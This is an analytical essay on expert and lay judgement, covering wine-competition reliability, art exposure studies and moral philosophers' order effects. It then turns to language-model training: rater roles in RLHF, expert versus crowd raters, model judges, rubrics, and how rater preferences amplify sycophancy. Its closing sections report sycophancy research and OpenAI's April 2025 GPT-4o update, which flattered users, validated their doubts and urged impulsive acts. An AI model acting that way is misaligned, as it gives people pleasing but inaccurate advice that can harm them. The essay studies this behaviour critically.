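Among the tasters who answered correctly, only about half preferred the better vintage or the reserve. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that even people who can taste the difference are as likely to prefer the "worse" wine. That conclusion is uncertain because roughly three-quarters of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If everyone who could really taste the difference had preferred the reserve, only about 62% of those who answered correctly would have preferred it, and a small experiment could easily fail to detect such a small preference.

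Another of Weil's results is harder to explain away. He asked the tasters who had picked out the odd glass, about half of the total, to match a critic's description to the right wine. Half of them succeeded, which is what guessing would produce. By the same arithmetic, about half of this group could really tell the wines apart. If the description had helped those tasters, about 75% of the group should have succeeded. The critic may have described the wine accurately, but in terms that only another critic could apply.

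### Scoring the same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether expert judges would give the same wine the same verdict when they tasted it again. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year.

About 10% of the wine judges scored the same wine within a single medal group each time. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a fault, such as the smell of a bad cork, than to rank two sound wines.

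This is a severe test because it compares each judge only with himself. When two judges disagree about a wine, a relativist can say that it is excellent for one and mediocre for the other. Here one judge gave the same wine different ratings within a single flight. Protagoras could still say that both ratings were right for him when he gave them, even if one was a bronze and the other a gold. But people who buy a wine for its gold medal expect to enjoy it later, and a judge who can't predict his own opinion of the next glass is poorly placed to predict theirs.

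Hodgson's simple count has a loophole, since a judge who gave every wine a silver medal would pass it perfectly. In a later paper, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, uses a statistic called weighted kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here means how far apart a judge's scores for the same wine are, so bronze and gold count as further apart than bronze and silver. Kappa is 1 for a judge who repeats his scores exactly, provided he doesn't give every wine the same score, and 0 for one whose repeat scores are no closer than chance. Hodgson suggests that an expert should reach 0.7, which means disagreeing with himself no more than 30% as much as chance would predict. In both his own study and one by Gawel and Godden, fewer than 30% of the judges reached that level.

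The 0.7 threshold is only a proposal, and more judges would meet a lower one. Tasting thirty wines in a row would also tire most palates, and a thin white may taste thinner after a heavy one. A critic who drinks half a bottle over dinner might be much more consistent. That would be a good defence of critics, but not of competitions, which award medals under the conditions Hodgson tested.

### Price and pleasure in blind tastings

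Goldstein and colleagues compared drinkers with and without training. They analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States in 2007 and 2008. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. The tasters and the people pouring knew only each wine's colour. Each taster rated a wine bad, okay, good or great before discussing it with anyone. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

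Untrained drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. For a wine costing ten times as much as another, the model predicts a rating about four points lower on a 100-point scale from untrained drinkers and about seven points higher from trained tasters. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups is fairly strong (*p* = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is not (*p* = 0.095). The difference between the groups grew when Goldstein and colleagues left out the cheapest 10% and the most expensive 10% of the wines.

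The effects are small. Price and training together account for about half of one percent of the variation in ratings, so knowing both would hardly help anyone guess whether a particular person liked a particular glass. The trained group also had only about sixty people, some of whom may have done no more than take a course.

Trained tasters' preference for more expensive wine does not establish that training teaches people to recognise quality. Price is a doubtful measure of quality, partly because critics influence it. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. Trained tasters may simply have learned to like what critics like, in which case the study measures agreement among experts. Or training may have had no effect, if people who already liked such wines were the ones who signed up for courses. Goldstein and colleagues leave this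 open.

They conclude, more practically, that ordinary drinkers shouldn't expect to enjoy a wine more because experts admire it. Unlike the vintner's forecast, a critic's score usually reflects what the critic enjoyed, and a customer may have different tastes.

The tastings had to be blind because people enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive. In one experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, people tasted the same wine under different price tags. The higher the price, the more pleasant they said the wine was, and their brain scans were consistent with what they said. In another, people drank beer with vinegar in it. Those told about the vinegar before tasting rated the beer lower than those told after tasting but before rating it. Being told beforehand seems to have changed how the beer tasted, not just what people were willing to say about it.

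Whether such an influence is irrelevant depends on what the judgement is for. A competition judge should ignore the price, because buyers want to know about the wine. But a host who mentions at dinner that the bottle was expensive may actually make the wine more pleasant for his guests. A restricted relativist would say that it tasted better to them and that nobody was mistaken.

### Looking again at bad paintings

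People often come to like things just by seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this explained taste in art, people might admire famous paintings mainly because they see them often, and Hume's test of time would measure little more than familiarity.

In "Mere Exposure to Bad Art", Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this with paintings they considered bad. They repeatedly showed people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Then they asked people how much they liked the pictures. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, exposure made people like the Millais paintings more and the Kinkades less.

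Their argument that quality matters runs as follows:

1. If familiarity alone decided how much people like a painting, seeing it more often would make them like it more, whoever painted it.
2. Seeing Kinkade's paintings more often made people like them less.
3. So people were also responding to something in the paintings themselves.
4. The most plausible candidate is that Kinkade's are worse, and that people notice this more as they go on looking.

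If the fourth step is right, lay viewers can perceive some of what critics perceive without a critic's guidance. Leon came to prefer whatever he had been eating, but the people who saw the Kinkades repeatedly did not come to prefer them, so repetition doesn't make people like just anything.

The fourth step is the weak one. Kinkade's pictures differ from Millais's in many ways besides quality, and people may tire of glowing cottage windows even in good paintings. Because the comparison included only one bad painter, we can't tell whether badness or something peculiar to Kinkade put people off. An experiment with several bad painters who have little else in common would be far more convincing.

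Meskin and colleagues considered using another painter, Eloyan, whose pictures seemed deliberately bad. But they began to find the pictures funny and clever and to like them, so they dropped Eloyan from the experiment. They reasoned that if the pictures had been bad by their criteria, they should have started to like them less. This may have been a sensible change of mind, and Hume would expect it of people who look carefully. But it is a risky way to choose pictures for a test, because researchers who stop calling a painting bad once they come to like it are less likely to find bad paintings that people come to like.

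### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Moral philosophers rarely get the kind of feedback that wine judges get when they find out which wine they tasted, but they have spent years thinking about problems that most people meet once, if at all. Even so, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's.

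Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions in which expertise would help. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other story, someone stops it either by pushing a hiker into its path (Push) or by pulling a lever that drops a person in front of it (Drop). People rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad.

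Across both groups, people rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. They apparently judged the switch more harshly after disapproving of pushing a man to his death. Only 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the share rose from 46% to 70%. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

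The wording of a problem mattered even more. In one story, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so both save 200 on average. When the outcomes were stated as the number of people saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, but 79% chose it when the same outcomes were stated as the number who would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

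Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar stories, but order and wording affected them just as much. Participants who were familiar with the problems, claimed expertise on them or had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. The share rating the two boxcar cases the same ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the order among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. Order therefore seems to have affected the specialists more, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance.

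Learning from the first case could justify a beginner's different judgement of the second, but this defence is less plausible for philosophers who have taught these cases for years. David Mandel offers a different defence for the disease problem. If people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, they have good reason to switch programmes when the wording changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that each wording should then have had the same effect whether people read it first or second, but answers to the second problem moved towards those people would have given under the opposite wording.

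### Moral skills that the experiments did not test

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, distinguishes two ways philosophers might do better than other people. They might have better intuitions, or they might use their intuitions better, for instance by discarding those that feel shaky. She also objects that the cases in the early studies were familiar to philosophers and new to everyone else, so the two groups were not doing the same task. What John Rawls called a considered judgement must be confident and stable over time, so a fleeting reaction to a questionnaire doesn't qualify.

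The 2015 results count against part of this objection. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no steadier than the rest, so at least some of them seem to mistake a passing reaction for a settled view. The evidence about how philosophers use their intuitions is more mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the cases in the opposite order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order no longer affected the principles they endorsed, though it still affected their verdicts.

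These experiments hardly tested other skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier findings that philosophers do unusually well on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students are better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The women who explained to Peter why a remark was sexist had another skill, noticing what mattered in a situation nobody had summarised for them. A boxcar story can't test this, because its author has already picked out the relevant facts. An ethicist with unreliable verdicts might still be worth consulting if she can show people considerations they have missed and let them reach their own verdict.

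*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagree about what it consists of. Their confidence is weak evidence of such expertise, because philosophers who claimed expertise on the boxcar cases were as easily swayed as those who didn't.

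The results of a newer experiment are slightly more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a study published in 2021 that tested five kinds of influence on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards him, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording clearly affected laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. In a version of the disease problem, the wording affected both groups.

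Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers have a real advantage in cases like the shark. They may be right, but the difference between the groups across all five stories was not statistically significant, and the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the five tests. The study also raises doubts about an older finding against philosophers, that they judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. Training may therefore protect people from some influences and not others, and so far only experiments can show which.

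### Whether practised judges converge

Hume expected critics with enough practice and delicacy to agree, apart from blameless differences of age, temperament and country. These results cast doubt on whether a professional title is good evidence of such qualities, since most of Hodgson's judges scored the same wine inconsistently. But Hume never expected many true judges, and Hodgson's method is a better way to find them than the key in the barrel in Hume's example. A competition could serve its judges the same wine more than once without telling them, and invite back only those who score it consistently.

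Inconsistent verdicts about quality are a reason to distrust the judges, but they don't settle whether there is a standard of quality. If Hodgson had asked the judges how much alcohol the wine contained, and they had given three different answers for the same bottle, we would conclude that they were bad at estimating alcohol, not that there was no fact about how much the wine contained.

Hume's standard was also a *joint* verdict, and a group can be much steadier than its members. Suppose that the scores of any two judges correlate only weakly, at *r* = 0.3. If two panels of *n* such judges score the same wines, the correlation between the panels' average scores will be

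*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The correlation between two panels' average scores is about 0.63 for panels of four and about 0.90 for panels of twenty. So two large panels could rank the wines in almost the same order, even though any two members would often disagree.

Averaging judges' scores removes only the errors that vary from judge to judge, so it can't remove a taste for oak that all the judges picked up from the same teachers. An average can also hide a real division of taste. If half of a panel loves a wine and the other half hates it, the wine will get a middling score that doesn't help anyone decide whether to drink it.

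A fairer test of Hume would therefore check whether the few judges who can tell similar wines apart and repeat their own scores, preferably judges trained in different places, rank the same wines alike. If they did, Hume's claim would be much more plausible than Hodgson's results suggest. If they disagreed, and their age, temperament or country didn't explain it, Hume would have trouble blaming a defect in any of them.

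## Expert and lay raters of language-model outputs

A wine competition averages its judges' scores to award medals. Developers of language models also combine many people's ratings into a single score, but they then train the model to produce more of whatever scored well. A bias shared by wine judges will disappoint some buyers that year, but one shared by raters can affect every answer the model gives afterwards.

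### From preferences to a single score

The usual way of training a language model with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when several people have rated the same outputs, developers must first combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. Some related methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences.

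Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score, *s*, and says that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

How often raters should prefer A depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters should prefer A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

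Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy. Answer A is warm and tells her to trust her own body. Answer B is dry and tells her to ring her doctor before changing the dose. Seventy lay raters all prefer A, and thirty physicians all prefer B. A won 70% of the comparisons, so

*s*_A − *s*_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The difference would also be 0.85 if a hundred similar people had found the choice hard and each had a 70% chance of picking A. Nobody could tell from the score which had happened. If the raters were similar, the two answers are nearly equally good by everyone's standards, whereas in the original case everyone who knows about the drug rejects A. Either way, training pushes the model towards answers like A. If the developer had hired seventy physicians and thirty lay people to compare the same two answers, the difference would have been −0.85 and training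 would have favoured B.

The formula treats disagreement as chance variation around a shared scale. This is reasonable when raters want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but it poorly describes two groups who know or care about different things.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether the developer should have hired more physicians depends on what the raters are for. Coyne complains that developers seldom explain this, and distinguishes three roles for raters.

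Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 model InstructGPT this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters may instead provide *evidence* on a question the designers could get wrong. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this second group, because its researchers let crowd workers (people paid for short online tasks) decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Raters may also have *authority* to decide how the system should behave. Designers then have a reason to follow the raters' decision because of who made it, even if the designers think it mistaken.

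| Role | What a rater can get wrong | Whom to choose | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would say | People who judge as the designers do | A single verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about preferences | What the community thinks or wants | A representative sample | Keep the percentages |
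| Authority | Nothing, if the view is a reasonable one | A random or representative group | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Only evidence about facts requires an answer that is true regardless of what anyone thinks. Evidence about preferences requires only a truth about what people in some community think. A rater acting as an extender can be wrong only about the designers. Raters with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, much as Protagoras's city decides what is just for that city.

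How to settle the patient's question depends on the raters' role. If they are giving evidence about whether it is safe to stop the drug, the developer should listen to the thirty physicians and did not need the other seventy people. If they are giving evidence about which answer patients would like, the physicians have no special standing, and the developer needs a representative sample of patients. If they are exercising authority, A wins provided that the hundred people fairly represent the public. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule all of them.

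Coyne therefore recommends separate ratings for separate questions. Physicians should check the dosage in an answer, the designers may choose its tone, and a sample of the community should say whether it is offensive. For political controversies he prefers authority, and his example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. A representative panel may have some standing to decide which topics a model discusses, but it has no standing to decide who won the election.

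Coyne also warns against mixing the roles. A developer who recruits raters to represent the public and then drops those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose of recruiting them. Vague instructions have a similar effect. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. The worst case is a company that keeps the final say but claims the public decided, because people who had little control then seem responsible for any harm.

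The authority role is the hardest to fill. Coyne thinks raters could acquire authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by their judgements. Developers mostly hire crowd workers, who are neither random nor representative, and a company can withdraw its agreement whenever it dislikes a result. Most existing lay ratings are therefore at best evidence.

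### What makes a reply empathic

If ratings are evidence, it matters whether experts and lay people rate things the same way. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions. The questions came from four sets, three from earlier studies and one that Kumar and colleagues introduced. One question was how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

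Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, the statistic Hodgson used for wine judges. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts counted this as dismissive, because it treated the person's trouble as everybody's. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged her to say more, and one thought it showed understanding.

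The experts agreed most about what a supporter had visibly done, such as asking a question or giving advice. But for some questions they had to predict a reaction, such as how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood. The recipient is the measure of whether that prediction is right, as the trainer was when the musician predicted what would sound in tune to him. Kumar and colleagues could compare the ratings with the recipients' own reports on six of the nine questions in one set. The crowd's ratings agreed with those reports more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

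This result counts against the view that experts are best at foreseeing other people's perceptions, though it may be partly misleading. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers might both have given high ratings out of politeness, so their ratings would agree even if neither group had noticed much about what they were rating. Even so, the experts had no better claim than the crowd to know how the recipients felt.

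Lay raters can also miss things in a reply that trained raters notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice, once without special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the model more soothing. It more often endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame when answering as a friend, and more often offered another way of seeing things when answering as a therapist. A majority of lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both found. Lay raters thought the friend and the therapist were about equally helpful.

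This doesn't make their ratings of helpfulness wrong, since a person who wants sympathy may find an endorsement helpful. But raters can't weigh a feature they haven't noticed, and some of these raters might have judged differently if someone had pointed it out.

### Trained and untrained readers of fiction

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets. The result does not show whether experienced readers would agree.

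Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested both expert and lay readers. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work.

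For writing quality, the results were as follows. The percentages for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| | Trained readers who chose the AI excerpt | General readers who chose it | Agreement among trained readers (κ) | Agreement among general readers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions only | About 27% | About 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
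| Model fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

With instructions only, a developer would get opposite rankings from the two groups. But the general readers barely agreed with one another, so their 57% average is a poor predictor of what the next reader will like.

Trained readers may agree because they attended similar programmes. They seem to have disliked a particular style. A simple dislike of machines can't explain their agreement, since they came to prefer the fine-tuned model's excerpts. The more confidently a detection program identified an excerpt as AI-generated, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for part of the effect. General readers' choices were hardly affected. After fine-tuning, the detection program identified only 3% of the AI excerpts, and the trained readers' objection largely disappeared.

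Hume would say that the trained readers had more practice and more to compare the excerpts with. But a phrase is a cliché only to someone who has met it before, and a general reader who enjoys it for the first time has not misread anything. The trained reader's verdict may predict well what the general reader will think after fifty more stories in the same style, which is a reason to consult her about a model that will write millions of stories. The experiment didn't test this prediction, and it used short excerpts and only 28 trained readers.

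### How far physicians agree

Medicine should be a better case for experts, because we can observe whether patients recover. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which grades models' answers to health questions using rubrics written by physicians. To check the grading, OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two to a case.

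The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would split on about 35%. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was therefore only a little under 0.4. On OpenAI's own measure, which is evidently stricter than counting splits, physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and a model grader agreed with physicians about as often.

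Differences between individual physicians, such as how lenient or strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was due to the particular case and to chance. Medical specialty did not help explain the variation either. Physicians mostly agreed about very good answers and split over borderline ones.

One finding bears on whether experts disagree about facts or values. The odds that physicians would split were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when medicine had no settled answer. Perhaps physicians agree on how to answer cautiously when they know a question is open, but make different guesses when they don't know a patient's circumstances. Similarly, *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts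 and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and some experts preferred code that runs fast on average, while other experts may have been thinking of the worst case. Some of these disagreements would presumably end if the question gave more detail. But missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Whether the choice of raters changes the ranking

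Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested whether such disagreements cancel out over thousands of comparisons, using a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had each judged the same pairs of answers. He looked first at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. These were the easier cases, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the whole dataset.

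Yet the six models ranked in the same order whether experts or the crowd judged them. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's share of wins by about two percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. Jha warns that the matching order was partly luck. He estimates a 28% chance that switching groups would change the order of six models, and an 86% chance for ten models spread over the same range. These estimates assume that each model's share shifts independently of the others', and they come from one researcher's preprint with only six models to check them against.

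The cancellation helps someone who wants to know which model is best overall. It probably helps much less in training, where a reward model learns from the individual comparisons. Jha acknowledges not having tested reward models.

### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are cheap and fast. In the studies of empathy and emotional support, models agreed with trained raters better than lay people did. In Jha's study, however, three model judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The difference may lie in the task, since Kumar's and Chi's models answered specific questions about a reply, while Jha's chose the better of two answers. Jha's models were also smaller, and they reversed their preference on between 24% and 45% of the pairs when he swapped the order of the answers.

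Model judges can nevertheless agree with one another more than human raters do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to reason about recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three newer or rival models then rated how comprehensive each step of its reasoning was, compared with the court's own. On a statistic similar to kappa, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But the models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

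Their warning is sound, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, so a chance-corrected statistic has very little variation to measure, and their scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time. On conciseness, the models agreed no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). The students' average is also an unreliable standard. By the formula for panels of wine judges, the averages of two such panels of three would correlate at only about 0.23, so even a perfect judge's scores could hardly correlate with this panel's average at more than about 0.48. A model that reaches 0.33 may be doing fairly well.

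Even without this study, arithmetic shows that one panel of judges can agree more than another and be less accurate. Suppose three judges are each right in 70% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them will agree 58% of the time, and the majority will be right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same texts to prefer long answers, they will always agree but be right only 70% of the time. For the same reason, Goldman's surveyor who copies his colleague adds no further evidence.

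Disagreement between models may be the more useful signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed most about the texts that a panel of models also disagreed about. A developer could use models to find the contested texts and pay people to judge those.

### Expert rubrics

One remedy is to have experts write down what a good answer must do, instead of asking which answer is better. A rater can then check, for example, whether the reply to a dizzy patient tells her to ring her doctor. This turns much of the judgement into questions of fact, on which experts have the best claim to be heard. It also lets other people read the standard and object to it, and draws attention to features, such as endorsement, that lay raters often miss.

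Rubrics don't remove disagreement among raters. Most of HealthBench's criteria include evaluative words, and its physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more of these words. A deeper objection to rubrics is that people can agree on every item and still disagree about the whole. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a pair of answers rated by 21 models and seven people. Every rater who had a view on the matter thought A was warmer and B more direct, but the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. The case is only an illustration, because the human vote was so close and A broke off before the end. It resembles a version of Hume's barrel in which everyone tastes the leather but they disagree about whether it improves the wine.

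Whoever sets a rubric's points for warmth and directness decides the cases that depend on how the two are weighed. Physicians who write a rubric can use their medical knowledge to identify dangerous advice, but not to decide how many points kindness should get.

### Separate scores for separate groups

A developer could instead score the answers separately for each group. Suppose 90% of lay raters prefer A and 90% of physicians prefer B. A's score minus B's is then ln 9, or about 2.2, for lay raters and −2.2 for physicians. The two figures show that preferences differ by training, which the single figure of 0.85 concealed. Coyne cites jury learning, which models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

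This is the most accurate record of what raters think, but it needs data that developers often discard. Jha found that one of the four datasets he examined no longer included raters' identities, and that in another, no two people had judged the same conversation. Somebody also has to choose the groups. Physicians disagree among themselves, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what needs explaining, whereas a majority vote would erase it.

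The model has to give the patient an answer. If the developer averages the two scores, A scores higher whenever lay people have more than half the weight. If the developer uses the score from the user's own group, the patient gets A because she is a lay person, even though she asked because she doesn't know what physicians know. A relativist might accept choosing a short story this way, but few people would want advice about a drug to be chosen like that.

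andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, a blog essay, objects to any approach that only reports what different people think. It imagines a therapist who, asked by a client whether to leave a partner, replies that one could leave or stay. The client wanted reasons. According to the essay, even questions that look like matters of taste have standards that people revise by argument, as critics did when they argued that the literary canon had wrongly left out women. Separate scores preserve the two verdicts on the patient's question but lose the physicians' reason for theirs, which might have changed the lay raters' minds.

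### Public votes

Developers can also let the public judge their models' answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, so no company chooses the winners. For judging the tone or level of detail of an everyday reply, there may be no better evidence than what many users prefer.

Large numbers don't make voters representative, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers of *The New York Times* compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. The sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point, but the voters had chosen to take a newspaper quiz. Voters may also reward answers for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found preferred answers more agreeable than rejected ones in every dataset it examined, including Chatbot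 Arena's, whichever of three models graded them. A vote on the dizzy patient's question would also have favoured A.

A vote on principles avoids some of these problems. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, a group chosen to represent the public picks the principles, and a language model then judges which outputs follow them. This comes closer to giving the public real authority than anything else developers have tried, because the public decides what matters without having to spot factual errors such as a wrong dose. If the public votes for accurate medical advice, physicians still have to say whether the advice is accurate, and if it also votes for kindness, someone has to decide what the model should do when the accurate answer is unkind.

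## Approval at the time of rating and benefit afterwards

The patient who asked about her dizziness would probably rate the answer that told her to trust her own body highly. If she then stopped taking the drug and spent the next week in hospital, she would rate it lower. Her first rating was an honest report of how the answer seemed to her when she read it. But people who call advice helpful are usually also predicting that it will help, and, as Socrates showed in his prediction argument, they can be wrong.

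This problem doesn't affect every answer. If a user asks for a joke and laughs, the joke has worked, whatever happens later. But most of the value of advice about drugs, money or quarrels depends on what the user does with it, and raters usually compare two answers within a single session, before they could know how the advice turned out. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for users' well-being, notes that these comparisons are cheap to collect and easy to train on. It argues that they give too much weight to making people feel better immediately and keeping the conversation smooth.

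### How raters' preferences produce sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, much as Plato's cook gave the children what they wanted to eat. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it only to answers that endorse a false belief the user has revealed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also include answers that affirm the user's actions or self-image. By their definition, a model can be sycophantic while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her. This kind of sycophancy is harder to detect because there is no agreed fact to check the answer against.

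Raters seem to reward sycophancy. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found a measurable tendency in people's preferences to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Training can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer, F, to a frank one, G, in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, F's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. If training achieves this balance exactly,

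odds of F over G after training = odds before training × e^(β × 0.2),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 10, the trained model will give F about 88% of the time. If β is 20, it will do so about 98% of the time, though nearly half of the raters' choices went the other way. Shaoshuai Meng, in a letter to *Science* that the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes, accordingly calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of such training.

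### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, first the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered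 people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

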